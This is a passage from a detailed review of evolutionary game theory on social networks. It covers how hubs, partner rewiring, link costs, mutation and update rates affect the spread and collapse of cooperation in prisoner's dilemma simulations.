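The contrast with Holme's result probably has more than one cause. Luthi and colleagues point to the noisy update rule and to the much smaller network in the earlier work, but only Holme's karate club was smaller, and his three large networks had 31 to 53 times as many players as Luthi's. A more likely cause is that co-authors form tight groups, in which a hub's neighbours also have many contacts in common. When each player compares itself with one neighbour chosen at random, a hub's neighbour in such a group seldom picks the hub and often picks someone who still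 follows the majority.

The copying rule alone can't explain the contrast, because some runs never recovered when the same three researchers switched a few hubs on Barabási–Albert networks, also under proportional imitation. The structure of co-author networks probably matters too. Kleineberg found that hubs sustained cooperation less well than clusters on such a network, but better than clusters on the Internet map, where degrees are much more unequal.

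## Networks that rewire as people play

In the models so far, players keep the same neighbours throughout, and most of the networks have hubs from the start. Hubs can also form during play if players can change partners. Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel showed this in *Cooperation, adaptation and the emergence of leadership* (2001). Players in their model start with similar numbers of links, and some defectors look for new partners. Most runs end with nearly everyone cooperating and one cooperator far better connected than the average player. If that player defects, cooperation can collapse across the network.

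### Two rules for changing partners

The model has 10,000 players on a random network with an average of eight links each, and 60% of them cooperate at the start. They play the weak prisoner's dilemma with summed payoffs. They follow the imitate-the-best rule and all update at the same time, without mutation.

In the 2001 version, two linked defectors each earn 0.1 from their game instead of 0. Cooperators never drop anyone, but a defector who has a richer neighbour drops each of its defecting neighbours with probability p and links to a randomly chosen player instead. The dropped neighbour loses a link and the new partner gains one, so the total number of links never changes.

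A simpler version of the 2001 model appears in Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel's *Co-evolution of dynamical states and interactions in dynamic networks* (2004) and in the 2005 article by Eguíluz, Zimmermann, Camilo Cela-Conde and San Miguel. In this version, two defectors earn nothing from each other. A player who copies a defector replaces its link to that defector with probability p and keeps all its other links. It can drop only one partner per round, whereas in the 2001 model it could drop all of its defecting neighbours.

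Both versions lead to much more cooperation than a fixed network does, even though they seem to favour defectors, who can leave partners that earn them little or nothing and may find cooperators to exploit.

### Six players, two outcomes

Eguíluz and colleagues illustrate their rules with six players, A to F, and a temptation of 1.3. F defects and the others cooperate. C is linked to A, D and E, B is linked to D, E and F, and A is linked to F. C earns 3, F earns 2.6, A earns 1, and B, D and E earn 2 each.

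A, D and E copy C and go on cooperating. B has no link to C, so it copies the defection of its richest neighbour, F, and may then replace its link to F. The same rules can lead to two very different outcomes.

Suppose B does replace the link, and its new partner is A, as in the original drawing. B now exploits three cooperators and earns 3.9, more than C's 3. A, D and E all copy B, which leaves C as the only cooperator. C then earns nothing, and one round later everyone defects.

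If B keeps its link to F, B earns only 2.6, so A, D and E continue to copy C. F, who now earns 1.3, copies B and may replace its link to B. If its new partner is C, F earns 2.6, sees that C earns 3, and starts cooperating. C then has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4. Nothing changes after that. B still exploits D and E, who earn 1 each, but they copy C because it earns more than B.

### From eight links to seventy-two

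A well-connected cooperator emerges through the second outcome. A defector happens to link to a cooperator who earns more, copies that cooperator in the next round, and keeps the link. The cooperator now has one more cooperating neighbour and a higher payoff, so the next defector to link to it is more likely to copy it.

Defectors choose new partners at random, so they are no more likely to choose this cooperator than any other player. But a player can lose links only while it is defecting, so one that keeps cooperating gains a link each time a defector chooses it and never loses any.

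In 2001, Zimmermann and colleagues defined the leader as the cooperator with the most links. With p = 1, they found these averages:

| Temptation b | Cooperators, fixed links | Cooperators, with rewiring | Leader's links | Best-connected defector's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 90% | 99% | 25.8 | 11.2 |
| 1.35 | 58% | 99% | 40.5 | 11.7 |
| 1.55 | 38% | 99% | 54.1 | 11.8 |
| 1.75 | 3% | 98% | 56.9 | 13.0 |
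| 1.95 | 1% | 96% | 72.1 | 14.0 |

At b = 1.95, the leader has about 72 links, nine times the average. All its neighbours cooperate, so it earns about 72, while the best-connected defector earns about 27. A defector would need 37 cooperating neighbours to earn more than the leader. The leader probably has more links at higher temptations because more players defect early on, so more of them look for new partners.

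Defectors earn more than cooperators on average, even though cooperators are the large majority. At b = 1.35, a typical defector has about eight links, all to cooperators, and so earns about 10.8, while the average cooperator earns about 7.9. This difference would make defection spread in a well-mixed population. It doesn't here because every cooperator whom a defector exploits can copy another cooperator who earns even more than the defector.

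Eguíluz and colleagues suggest why the rewiring rule doesn't help defectors in the end. The cooperators that a successful defector exploits copy it and then drop their links to it, so it loses partners. Some of these new defectors link to cooperators who have many cooperating neighbours, copy them, and so begin cooperating again.

### Who copies whom

A run has settled when neither the strategies nor the links change any more. In their 2004 paper, Zimmermann and colleagues give the conditions for this. No two defectors can have a link to each other, and wherever a defector exploits a cooperator,

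payoff of the player the victim copies > defector's payoff > victim's payoff

where the player the victim copies is also a cooperator. If the defector earned more than that player, the victim would copy the defector instead. If the defector earned less than the victim, the defector would have a richer cooperator to copy. In the six-player network that settled, the three payoffs are 4, 2.6 and 1. These conditions also mean that the richest player in a settled network is always a cooperator.

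The imitation network has an arrow from each player to the neighbour it copies. In a settled network, these arrows form trees. Each cooperator copies a richer one, and the chain ends at a cooperator with no richer neighbour.

Eguíluz and colleagues use this map to define three roles. A leader is a cooperator at the top of a tree, a slightly different definition from the one used in 2001. Conformists are the cooperators below it, who copy richer cooperators and so never change strategy. Exploiters are the defectors, who don't copy anyone and aren't copied. In the six-player network, C is the leader, B is the exploiter and the others are conformists.

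In one run with b = 1.75 and p = 0.1, the richest leader's tree contained about half of the 10,000 players. Most of them had no direct link to the leader, but a change in its strategy could reach them through the players they copied.

Some players can become leaders even when everyone has the same number of links and the links never change. Zhihai Rong and colleagues studied such networks and, for each player, kept only the link to the neighbour it copied most often, which gave what they call the learning skeleton. Players who spent more time cooperating were more likely to become leaders, according to AIP Publishing's *Prisoner's Dilemma Game Reveals Cooperation Leads to Leadership* (2019). The cause of this correlation could run in either direction, because a player whose neighbours copy its cooperation earns more and so has less reason to start defecting.

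### Two ways to start a cascade

Before a run settles, a cascade can start without any outside disturbance. A defector looking for a new partner may link to a poorer cooperator. If that cooperator has no richer neighbour to copy, it copies the defector, and the players who copy it may then defect too. The effect is largest when a defector richer than the leader links to the leader.

Zimmermann and colleagues saw this mainly when the temptation was high and p was around 0.05. With p close to 1, the leader gained links so quickly that it was usually the richest player. At p = 0.05 it gained them more slowly, and a defector sometimes overtook it, which was always followed by a large cascade.

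In one such run, with b = 1.75, nearly everyone was defecting by about round 150, but a very rich leader remained. Defectors looking for new partners kept linking to it and copying it, and by about round 200 cooperation was rising again. The richest defectors had also begun to earn less, because they had fewer cooperators to exploit. Cooperation reached its lowest point at about the time the leader became the richest player again.

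This trigger is impossible in a settled network because no defector has a defecting neighbour to replace. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore made the leader defect by hand to see what would happen. They did this at round 200 of a run with b = 1.75 and p = 0.05, which had settled by about round 180. Cooperation went through large swings before the network settled again at a high level.

Eguíluz and colleagues did the same with b = 1.7 and p = 1. They kept the links fixed for the first 200 rounds, and cooperation stayed low. Once rewiring began, cooperation swung widely from about round 220 to round 300, then settled at a high level. At round 500, they made the richest leader defect. Cooperation again swung widely before the network settled into a new cooperative state.

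The first step is the same as when a hub mutates in the two-hub model. The leader's payoff jumps, from 57 to almost 100 if it has 57 cooperating neighbours and b = 1.75, and all its neighbours copy it. In the later version of the model with p = 1, they also cut their links to it immediately, so the old leader loses its links as well as its payoff, and another cooperator has to take its place.

On the fixed network of the two-hub model, cooperation could recover only if the defecting hub copied the one rich cooperator it was linked to. With rewiring, defectors anywhere in the network can find a surviving rich cooperator and copy it.

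The first recovery may not last. As cooperation returns, the remaining defectors have more players to exploit, and one of them may again become richer than the best-connected cooperator. Zimmermann and colleagues compare these failed recoveries to the labours of Sisyphus. They conclude that a lasting recovery depends on where the links between cooperators are, as well as on how many cooperators there are.

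The evidence from the forced switches is limited because each plot shows a single run. Zimmermann and colleagues report that changing the strategy of a player who isn't the leader usually causes only a brief disturbance, but they don't say how often they tried this. Holme and colleagues' flips on fixed networks give a better idea of how many players can cause a large change.

### When cooperation never returns

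Without mutation, full defection is permanent. Eguíluz and colleagues measured the risk of reaching it at b = 1.6 and p = 0.01. Full defection occurred in 6% of runs with 10,000 players and 80% of runs with 1,000. A higher temptation or fewer cooperators at the start also increased the risk.

Cooperation is probably safer in a large population because recovery can start from a single rich cooperator who survives the cascade. As a rough check, if 10,000 players behaved like ten separate groups of 1,000, and cooperation disappeared only if it failed in all ten, the risk would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, not far from the observed 6%.

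In their 2004 paper, Zimmermann and colleagues left runs that ended in full defection out of their averages, so the high cooperation levels reported for this model may be higher than the average over all runs. If 80% of runs with 1,000 players end in full defection, that average can't exceed 20%, even if everyone cooperates in the rest.

Repeated random changes of strategy also make full defection more likely. In the 2001 version, leaders remained dominant if the changes were rare enough for the network to recover between them. When the changes were more frequent, the network reached full defection if the temptation to defect exceeded a certain level.

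The settled mixture of cooperators and defectors also depends on summing each player's payoffs rather than averaging them. With averaged payoffs, a defector whose neighbours all cooperated would outscore every cooperator. Those neighbours would then have no richer cooperator to copy, so the network could settle only once no defector was exploiting a cooperator.

Eguíluz and colleagues describe their rules as extreme and conservative. They expect cooperation to be higher if cooperators can leave defectors, and think this could also limit the cascades. They report that it makes no important difference if players revise their strategies at different times, although the 2004 paper reports this only for the average level of cooperation.

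### Booms and crashes

In another kind of changing network, players join and leave. *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues, 2011) simulates 100 players. At each step, a newcomer joins and a randomly chosen player leaves, so the population stays at 100, but the number of links can grow.

The newcomer chooses a role model, favouring players with high total payoffs, and copies its strategy unless the newcomer mutates. In the main example, the newcomer links to the role model with probability 0.6 and to each of the role model's neighbours with probability q = 0.85. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by a third of the benefit it gives to each neighbour, and one newcomer in 10,000 mutates.

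Most of the time, everyone cooperates and the network is densely connected. Occasionally, a defecting mutant earns more than the cooperators around it, newcomers copy it, and defection takes over. The network breaks up only afterwards. Once everyone defects, all payoffs are zero and newcomers no longer favour well-connected role models.

Recovery starts slowly because a lone cooperator earns less than anyone else. But if a newcomer happens to copy it and link to it, the two earn more than the defectors. More newcomers then copy them, and cooperation and the number of links grow together.

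Cavaliere and colleagues found that total payoffs were highest near the value of q that produced the most crashes and recoveries. At q = 0.6, crashes and recoveries were about a hundred times rarer than at q = 0.75, but the cooperators were in small isolated groups and earned little. With more links, cooperators earned more, but defectors could also spread more easily.

But sudden swings don't require a network. In *Instability in Evolutionary Games*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2012) removed both the links and the payoffs. Each newcomer copied a random player, with rare mutations, and the population still jumped between full cooperation and full defection.

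This happens because a mixed population changes quickly. Without mutation, if n of N players cooperate, the number of cooperators rises by one with probability n(N − n)/N² per step and falls by one with the same probability. Changes are most frequent when the population is evenly mixed and rare when nearly everyone has the same strategy, so the population spends most of its time near the two extremes. When a single mutant takes over a population of 100 players by chance, the takeover takes about 10,000 steps on average. That looks instantaneous in a run of 100 million steps, the length Cavaliere and colleagues used.

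When Yang and colleagues let newcomers favour players with high payoffs in a snowdrift game, the population cooperated most of the time, with short outbreaks of defection. When newcomers linked to random players instead, the number of links they made had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that imitation and mutation are the main causes of the swings, but they accept that the placement of links could matter in Cavaliere's model, where newcomers link to their role model's neighbours.

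This objection doesn't apply to the cascades in Zimmermann's model, which has 10,000 players and no mutation. Random copying alone would need about 10,000 generations to spread one player's strategy through the population, but the cascades last a few dozen rounds at most.

In a growing network, a defecting hub can limit its own growth. *Complex Cooperative Networks from Evolutionary Preferential Attachment* (2008) describes networks in which newcomers prefer to link to players with high payoffs. In these networks, a newcomer who joins a rich defecting hub eventually copies it. The newcomer then earns nothing, so it attracts no links of its own.

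### Which players do the most damage

Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016) measured the risk of a crash directly in *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*. They turned off mutation, placed one defector in a network of cooperators, and repeated this 20,000 times at each value of q. Cooperation almost always survived when q was below a threshold, but was much less likely to survive above it. The threshold was lower when newcomers favoured high payoffs more strongly.

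Near the threshold, the network took longer to eliminate the defector, and more players defected before cooperation recovered. Both could serve as warning signs. Restoring cooperation was harder than losing it, because a single cooperator placed among defectors was never certain to take over, whatever the value of q.

Yang, Benko and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of influential invaders in evolutionary populations*, asked which players in the same kind of network would do the most damage if they started defecting. They compared choosing players at random with choosing them by degree or by betweenness, which measures how often a player lies on the shortest paths between others.

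Their own method chooses the defectors one at a time. Each remaining player's score starts with the number of its neighbours who have not yet been chosen. For every neighbour already chosen, the method then adds

α + β × (the number of that neighbour's own neighbours already chosen)

The method next chooses the player with the highest score. It tends to choose defectors close together when α = 1 and β = 0.1, and it spreads them out when α = −1 and β = −0.1. For example, if three of a player's ten neighbours are already chosen, and each of those three has two chosen neighbours, the player scores 7 + 3 × 1.2 = 10.6 under the first setting and 7 − 3 × 1.2 = 3.4 under the second. For a single defector, both settings choose the player with the most links.

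Yang and colleagues found that when newcomers only weakly favoured high payoffs and there were few defectors, any of the informed ways of placing the defectors did more damage than placing them at random. If there were many defectors, spreading them out did the most damage. When newcomers strongly favoured high payoffs, placing the defectors close together around the best-connected players did the most damage.

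This difference arises because strong selection creates hubs. In these simulations, a cooperator gains about 6.7 from each cooperating neighbour. Under weak selection, a cooperator with ten such neighbours is 1.4 times as likely to become a role model as one with five, but under strong selection it is 24 times as likely. A few players therefore collect many of the links under strong selection. When links are spread more evenly, defectors placed together waste many of their links on each other.

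The choice of role model can also make a network harder for defectors to invade. In *Aiding the resilience of cooperation through the use of network rankings* (2024), newcomers use public rankings of the players to decide whom to copy. Some rankings greatly increased payoffs, while others protected better against defectors. Favouring players with low betweenness was a compromise that raised payoffs moderately and kept resistance to invasion strong.

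Yang, Cavaliere and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Evolutionary Graph Theory*, trained neural networks to predict whether cooperation would recover or disappear in fixed networks of 100 players, 10% of whom defected at the start. The neural networks received the numbers of cooperators, defectors and each type of link during the first part of a run.

Under strong selection, the predictions were only about 60% accurate after 100 steps or fewer, but improved after 500 or 1,000. Accuracy was high under weak selection, but high accuracy is easier to reach there. If payoffs had no effect, the initial 10% of defectors would take over in about 10% of runs, so a model that always predicted recovery would be right about 90% of the time.

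Cooperation disappeared less often on scale-free networks than on random or small-world ones, and the predictions were more accurate there. But the neural networks had no data on which players were defecting. Adding the hubs' strategies to their input would show whether a defecting hub gives earlier warning of a collapse than the total number of defectors does.

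## Costly links and switching between two levels of cooperation

In the weak prisoner's dilemma, the lowest payoff from a game is zero, so when a player's payoffs are summed over all games, extra links never lower a hub's total. In practice, contacts take time and effort to maintain, and hubs have the most contacts. If every link has a cost, hubs can lose the high payoffs that lead others to copy them. Near a particular cost, cooperation on a scale-free network falls abruptly, and the population can switch back and forth between high and low levels of cooperation.

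### Why hubs pay the most

Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (2007), charges both players a cost γ for each link between them:

| A player's payoff when... | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| it cooperates | 1 − γ | −γ |
| it defects | b − γ | −γ |

The cost of a link, γ, is the same whatever the two players do, so defecting is as tempting as before. But the cost changes how the payoffs of players with different degrees compare. If a share q of a player's k neighbours cooperate, the player earns k(q − γ) in total by cooperating and k(bq − γ) by defecting.

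At γ = 0.5, a cooperating hub with 100 neighbours earns 20 if 70 of them cooperate, but −20 if only 30 do. A cooperator with ten neighbours earns 2 if seven of them cooperate and −2 if three do. Hubs therefore still earn the most when cooperation is common but lose the most when it is rare.

In these models, the cost of links matters only when players have different degrees and their payoffs are summed. If everyone has the same degree, everyone has the same total cost, which cancels out when payoffs are compared. If payoffs are averaged instead, the cost also cancels because it lowers every player's average by exactly γ.

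Masuda compared Barabási–Albert networks with an average degree of 8 to random networks in which every player had eight neighbours. Each network had 5,000 players, who used proportional imitation. At b = 1.5, payoffs on the Barabási–Albert network rose with degree when γ was below 0.24. When γ was 0.24 or higher, payoffs fell with degree, hubs changed strategy more often than other players, and strategies spread to hubs from players with few links.

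The scale-free network's advantage then shrank quickly. At γ = 0.3, it had more cooperators than the equal-degree network only for temptations up to 1.4. At γ = 0.6 this limit was 1.1, and at γ = 1 the advantage was gone.

Above a link cost of about 2, about half of the players on the scale-free network cooperated at every level of temptation. This apparent improvement arose because half had cooperated at the start and players with few links kept their first strategy, some for more than 300,000 generations. Masuda expects cooperation to fall eventually.

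These simulations did not include mutation, but Masuda expected that a cooperating hub could defect through an irrational choice and set off a surge of defection around it.

### An abrupt fall in cooperation

*Phase transitions in the prisoner's dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi, 2025) models such mistakes and looks closely at the cost at which cooperation drops. It uses the same payoffs on Barabási–Albert networks of 10,000 players with an average degree of 4.

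Players revise their strategies one at a time in random order. A round consists of 10,000 revisions, about one per player. The revising player picks a random neighbour and uses the Fermi rule, with noise K = 0.01, to decide whether to copy its strategy. With so little noise, the player is almost certain to copy a neighbour that earned 0.1 more. In one revision out of 1,000, the player instead switches strategy by mistake, regardless of payoffs.

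Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi start each simulation with half of the players cooperating, run it for 100,000 rounds, and then average the cooperator density over another 1,000. They do 1,000 runs for each setting. When the temptation b is 1.1, almost everyone cooperates until the link cost reaches about 0.58. Cooperation then falls abruptly to a much lower level, at which both strategies survive. With a higher temptation, the drop occurs at a lower cost.

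The fall also occurs under the imitate-the-best rule, again with mistakes, in *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks*, an earlier article by the same two researchers and Jakub Łącki. At b = 1.5, cooperation fell abruptly at a cost of about 0.46. Random networks, which have no hubs, showed no such transition.

Cooperation is fragile when each link costs 0.58. At b = 1.1, for example, a hub with 100 neighbours earns 42 when it and all its neighbours cooperate. If it defects by mistake, it earns 52, and its neighbours begin to copy it. About half of the players in such a network have only two links, and a cooperator whose two links are to the defecting hub and another cooperator earns −0.16. Once 48 of the hub's neighbours have defected, the hub earns −0.8, which is less than these cooperators earn, so it is likely to copy one of its remaining cooperating neighbours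 soon.

But returning to cooperation doesn't restore the hub's influence. With 52 cooperating neighbours, it earns 52 − 58 = −6. It needs 58 cooperating neighbours to earn more than even a two-link defector whose other neighbour also defects. At a cost of 0.3 per link it would need 31, and with free links only two. Some neighbours may return to cooperation through their other contacts, but the higher the cost, the more must return before the hub can win over the rest.

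This fits Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi's account, in which a hub's mistaken switch to defection causes only a temporary decline in cooperation at low costs but can move the whole population to the lower level near the critical cost. However, they don't plot the hubs' strategies beside the cooperator density or deliberately switch a hub's strategy as Holme and colleagues did, so the role they give to hubs is an interpretation.

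### Two peaks in the histogram

The fall happens over a narrow range of costs around 0.58, where the population alternates between near-full cooperation and the mixed state, staying at each level for a while before switching.

A histogram of the cooperator density over a long run has two peaks, one at each level, because the population spends little time in between. Nearly all the counts are in the cooperation peak at the low-cost end of the range and in the mixed-state peak at the high-cost end.

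The average density can be misleading. If a population spends half its time at each level, the average lies midway between the peaks, at a density the population rarely has.

In plots of individual runs, the density moves between the two levels, so the two peaks in the histogram can't be explained by combining runs that each stayed at one level forever. Holme and colleagues found several such peaks on real networks, whereas here there are only two.

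### Waiting times and population size

The Ising model, a simplified magnet made of arrows on a grid, each pointing up or down, shows a similar pattern. Two neighbouring arrows have less energy when they point the same way, and heat flips arrows at random. Below a critical temperature, most arrows point the same way, but in a finite grid the majority occasionally reverses, so a histogram of the share pointing up also has two peaks.

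In the magnet, reversals become much rarer as the grid grows. In *Magnetization reversal times in the 2D Ising model*, Brendel, Barkema and van Beijeren calculated the average wait for a reversal at several temperatures, counted in rounds of one attempted flip per arrow. At one of these temperatures, going from a 16 × 16 grid to a 32 × 32 grid, which has four times as many arrows, made the wait about 2,100 times as long, increasing it from about 309,000 rounds to about 649 million.

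This happens because a reversal usually starts with a strip of flipped arrows across the whole grid, and forming the strip's borders takes energy in proportion to their length. A 16 × 64 grid has as many arrows as a 32 × 32 grid but reverses about 500 times as often, since the strip only has to cross the short side. An infinite magnet would stay in its starting state forever.

Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi report that in their game, by contrast, the expected time before a switch does not depend on population size. They infer this from simulations and have not proved it. If it is true, even an infinite population would keep switching between the two levels.

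The result is plausible because a given hub flips by mistake about once in 1,000 rounds, whether the population has 1,000 players or a million. If one such flip is enough to start a switch, switching doesn't require a longer chain of unlikely events in a larger population, whereas it does in a larger magnet.

Hubs alone would not have this effect. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2010), in *Nucleation in scale-free networks*, simulated the Ising model on Barabási–Albert networks with an average degree of 6. They added a magnetic field that favoured "up" and started with most nodes pointing down. The rate of switching fell exponentially with network size. With 1,000 nodes, nearly half had to flip before a switch was more likely than not, and the nodes with few links flipped first.

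In the Ising model, a node is less likely to flip when more of its neighbours point the same way it does. At Chen and colleagues' temperature and field, a node with six neighbours, all pointing down, has about a 1.7% chance of flipping up per attempt. For a node with 100 such neighbours, the chance is less than 1 in 10³³. In Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi's game, the chance of a mistake is 0.1% whether a player has six neighbours or 100. When Chen and colleagues fixed the best-connected node in the "up" position, the network switched about 10³⁶ times as fast. Hubs can therefore strongly affect switching in the Ising model too, but they almost never flip first.

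Even if each hub makes mistakes at a constant rate, the wait between switches may change as the population grows. In a Barabási–Albert network of 10,000 players with an average degree of 4, the biggest hub has about 200 neighbours, or 2% of the population, and about six players have 100 or more. With a million players, the biggest hub has about 2,000 neighbours, or 0.2% of the population, and about 590 players have 100 or more. Hubs therefore make more mistakes in total in a larger population, but each mistake directly reaches a smaller share of it. The wait stays constant only if these effects balance, which we can't determine from the error rate alone.

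The error rate also explains a fall in cooperation better than a return to it. A hub that starts cooperating by mistake among mostly defecting neighbours gets a negative payoff from most of its links, so few will copy it. Cooperation can probably return only once many of a hub's neighbours are already cooperating, and it is less clear why the time this takes should not depend on population size.

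Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi also find that the range of costs in which the population switches narrows as the population grows, which limits how widely the result can hold. Some costs produce switching in a small population but only one level of cooperation in a large one. At those costs, the share of time spent at each level changes with population size, so the wait before leaving at least one level must change too. The wait could still be the same for all population sizes at the critical cost. They don't report the waiting times, so it is unclear how they made the comparison.

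Games without mistakes behave more like the magnet. *Large Fluctuations in Anti-Coordination Games on Scale-Free Graphs* (Sabsovich, Mobilia and Assaf, 2017) studies snowdrift-type games in which payoffs only weakly influence copying. Cooperators and defectors coexist for a long time until chance eliminates one of them. If each step picks a random link and one of the two linked players copies the other, the time until this happens grows exponentially with the number of players N, just as it does without a network.

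If each step instead picks a random player, who then copies a random neighbour, hubs shorten the wait because many players copy them. In this case, the logarithm of the wait grows as N^α, with

α = 2(ν − 2)/(ν − 1)

where ν is the exponent of the power law for degrees, between 2 and 3. At ν = 2.5, α is 2/3. Doubling the population then multiplies the logarithm of the wait by about 1.6 instead of 2, so a larger population still waits much longer.

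Sabsovich and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from simulations. Earlier work by two of them, on networks of up to 4,000 players, found that hubs changed the waiting time under the link-based rule too, but the effect disappeared in larger networks.

### Finding the threshold with averages

Simple calculations can estimate the critical cost without simulating the network. In their earlier article, Miękisz, Mohamadichamgavi and Łącki start by considering one defector among cooperators. If d is the average degree, the defector earns d(b − γ) on average.

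Its neighbours have more links than the average player, because a player with 100 links appears in 100 neighbourhoods and a player with two appears in only two. The average degree of a neighbour is

K = (average of the squared degrees) / (average degree)

A cooperating neighbour with K links, one of them to the defector, earns (K − 1)(1 − γ) − γ. This equals the defector's payoff when

γ = (K − bd − 1) / (K − d)

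With 10,000 players and an average degree of 8, K is about 18.4. The formula gives a critical cost of 0.52 at b = 1.5 and 0.21 at b = 1.9, which the three researchers describe as in good agreement with their simulations. The formula is less accurate at an average degree of 12, where it gives 0.55 but they show a population switching at a cost of 0.46.

Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi use a more detailed method called pair approximation, which tracks the share of players who cooperate and the share of links that join two cooperators. Dividing the second share by the first gives p, the chance that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. For example, if 80% of players cooperate and 72% of links join two cooperators, p is 0.9.

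The method assumes that each of a player's neighbours cooperates or defects independently, with these chances. From this it calculates how often players of each degree have each possible number of cooperating neighbours, what they earn, and how likely they are to copy a neighbour. But it gives the neighbour they might copy the average payoff for that neighbour's strategy, which is K(p − γ) − p for a cooperating neighbour of a defector. Two equations then describe how the shares of cooperators and of cooperating pairs change over time.

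When b = 1.1 and half the players, chosen at random, start as cooperators, the equations predict full cooperation at a cost of 0.5901 and almost total defection at 0.5902. The predicted threshold is the midpoint, 0.59015, close to the 0.58 in the simulations. The equations match the simulations better at low temptations than at high ones.

Equations that use an average neighbour can locate the threshold because the general direction of change depends on thousands of ordinary comparisons, whose differences largely cancel. With p = 1 and γ = 0.58, the average cooperating neighbour earns about 2.9, while a cooperating hub with 200 neighbours, one of whom defects, earns 83. The equations never compare a player with a neighbour who earns that much, so they can't reproduce a jump that one hub sets off.

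Mistakes have no sudden effect in these equations either, because 0.1% of players of every degree switch strategy at a steady rate, whereas in the simulation a single hub switches in a given round and many players react. The solution therefore settles at one level of cooperation and stays there. Above the threshold that level is also wrong, since the equations predict almost total defection and the simulations show a mixture of cooperation and defection.

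### A tipping point that moves

Another way to summarise a network is to simulate it and measure whether cooperation tends to rise or fall at each cooperator density. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) call this measure the average gradient of selection in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*.

At any moment, each player has some probability of changing strategy if it is the next to revise. This depends on how many of its neighbours have the other strategy and how much they earn. Add up these probabilities for all defectors and divide by the number of players, and the result is the chance that the next revision adds a cooperator. The same sum for cooperators gives the chance that it removes one. The gradient is the difference:

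G = (chance of one more cooperator) − (chance of one fewer)

If these chances are 3% and 2%, G is +0.01 and cooperation tends to grow. Pinheiro and colleagues average G over every moment when the population has a given number of cooperators. They ran 20 million simulations on 1,000 networks for each network type, with 1,000 players and an average degree of 4 in every network. Players use the Fermi rule with summed payoffs and play a full prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator loses b − 1 against a defector.

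In a well-mixed population, G would be negative at every density between 0 and 1. When all players in a network had the same degree, G was positive at low and medium densities, except in a small region near zero, and negative at high densities. The population therefore moved towards a stable mixture, as it would in the snowdrift game.

The pattern reversed on Barabási–Albert networks. As in Pacheco and colleagues' earlier calculation, cooperation tended to shrink when the density of cooperators was below a tipping point and grow when it was above. Each player still faces a prisoner's dilemma, but the population behaves as if it were playing a coordination game such as the stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the others. Cooperators must first take over the hubs, which is difficult when cooperators are few, but cooperation spreads quickly once they do.

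The tipping point also moves during a run. Pinheiro and colleagues calculated it for successive generations at b = 1.25 and found that it fell over time. Two of their runs started with 50% cooperators. In one, enough cooperators survived until the tipping point had fallen below the cooperator density, and everyone ended up cooperating. In the other, the density stayed below the tipping point, and everyone ended up defecting.

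These results come from networks with either equal or very unequal degrees. *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* (Pinheiro and Hartmann, 2017) examined networks between these extremes and found that cooperation does well in large networks only when degrees are at least somewhat unequal.

### What mutation changes

Pinheiro and colleagues' model had no mutation, so a population that reached full cooperation or full defection stayed there. Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2017) added mutation in *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks* by having the player flip its strategy with probability m after each revision.

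On Barabási–Albert networks with summed payoffs and b = 1.25, the tipping point without mutation was at 40% cooperators. It rose with the mutation rate m and had disappeared at m = 0.01, where the gradient indicated a single stable level of 14% cooperators. Ichinose and colleagues explain that mutation turns cooperating hubs into defectors, after which cooperation has almost no chance of recovering.

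They then checked these predictions against the average cooperator density in 500 runs. The predictions matched well on networks where everyone had the same degree. At m = 0.01, for example, cooperation on an equal-degree random network settled at 41%, almost exactly as predicted. On Barabási–Albert networks, it settled at about 47.5% instead of the predicted 14%.

The gradient also predicted the wrong outcome for some runs without mutation. When 20% of players cooperated at the start, well below the tipping point, every run should have ended in full defection. 407 runs did, but the other 93 ended in full cooperation. Ichinose and colleagues attribute the errors to the gradient averaging over populations whose hubs cooperate and populations whose hubs defect.

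The 47.5% average might be misleading. Without mutation, the average density was 18.6%, although no run settled near that level. With m = 0.01, mutation flips each hub's strategy about once in 100 rounds, and the runs last 1,000 rounds. Single runs could therefore be switching between high and low cooperation, as in Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi's model, while the average over 500 runs stays flat. Checking this would require a histogram of the density in single runs with mutation, because Ichinose and colleagues show individual runs only without mutation.

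## Hubs that update slowly, conform or never change

Altering how hubs switch strategies is one way to test whether their switches drive collective change. Researchers have made hubs update more slowly, made them follow the majority of their neighbors, and fixed some players' strategies permanently. Most of these studies measure how much cooperation survives or which strategy wins, and don't count sudden changes in cooperation. They are therefore better evidence that hubs affect cooperation than that hubs cause it to change suddenly.

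### Slow hubs on a double star

In *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, Yao Meng and colleagues give every player its own update rate, which is how often it revises its strategy on average. They use the full prisoner's dilemma, with a benefit g and a cost c, and average each player's payoffs. A player who revises always copies a neighbour, choosing each one with probability proportional to

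1 + δ × (that neighbour's average payoff)

The player's own payoff doesn't matter. Meng and colleagues use weak selection, setting δ at 0.01, so a player is only 1% more likely to copy a neighbour who earns 1 than one who earns 0.

Each run starts with one randomly placed cooperator among defectors and ends when everyone has the same strategy. If payoffs had no effect, the cooperator would take over a population of N players in one run out of N. Selection favours cooperation if takeovers are more common than that, which happens when g/c is above a critical ratio.

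On a double star, the network of the two-hub model, a successful takeover usually has four stages:

1. One of the hubs starts cooperating.
2. Its leaves copy it, and together they form a stable cluster.
3. The other hub copies the first.
4. The remaining leaves follow.

The takeover can fail if a hub copies a defecting neighbour too early. If each hub has 50 leaves and all players update equally often, the chance that all the leaves update before their hub is only 1 in 51. If each player's update rate is instead one over its degree, the hub updates 1/51 as often as a leaf, and the chance rises to about 92%.

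### The critical ratio

Meng and colleagues calculate the critical ratio from random walks on the network. Choose a player with probability proportional to its degree, then take n random steps along the links to reach another player. Now start a random walker at each of the two players, and let a walker leave each player it visits at that player's update rate. Write η(n) for the average time until the walkers meet. The critical ratio is

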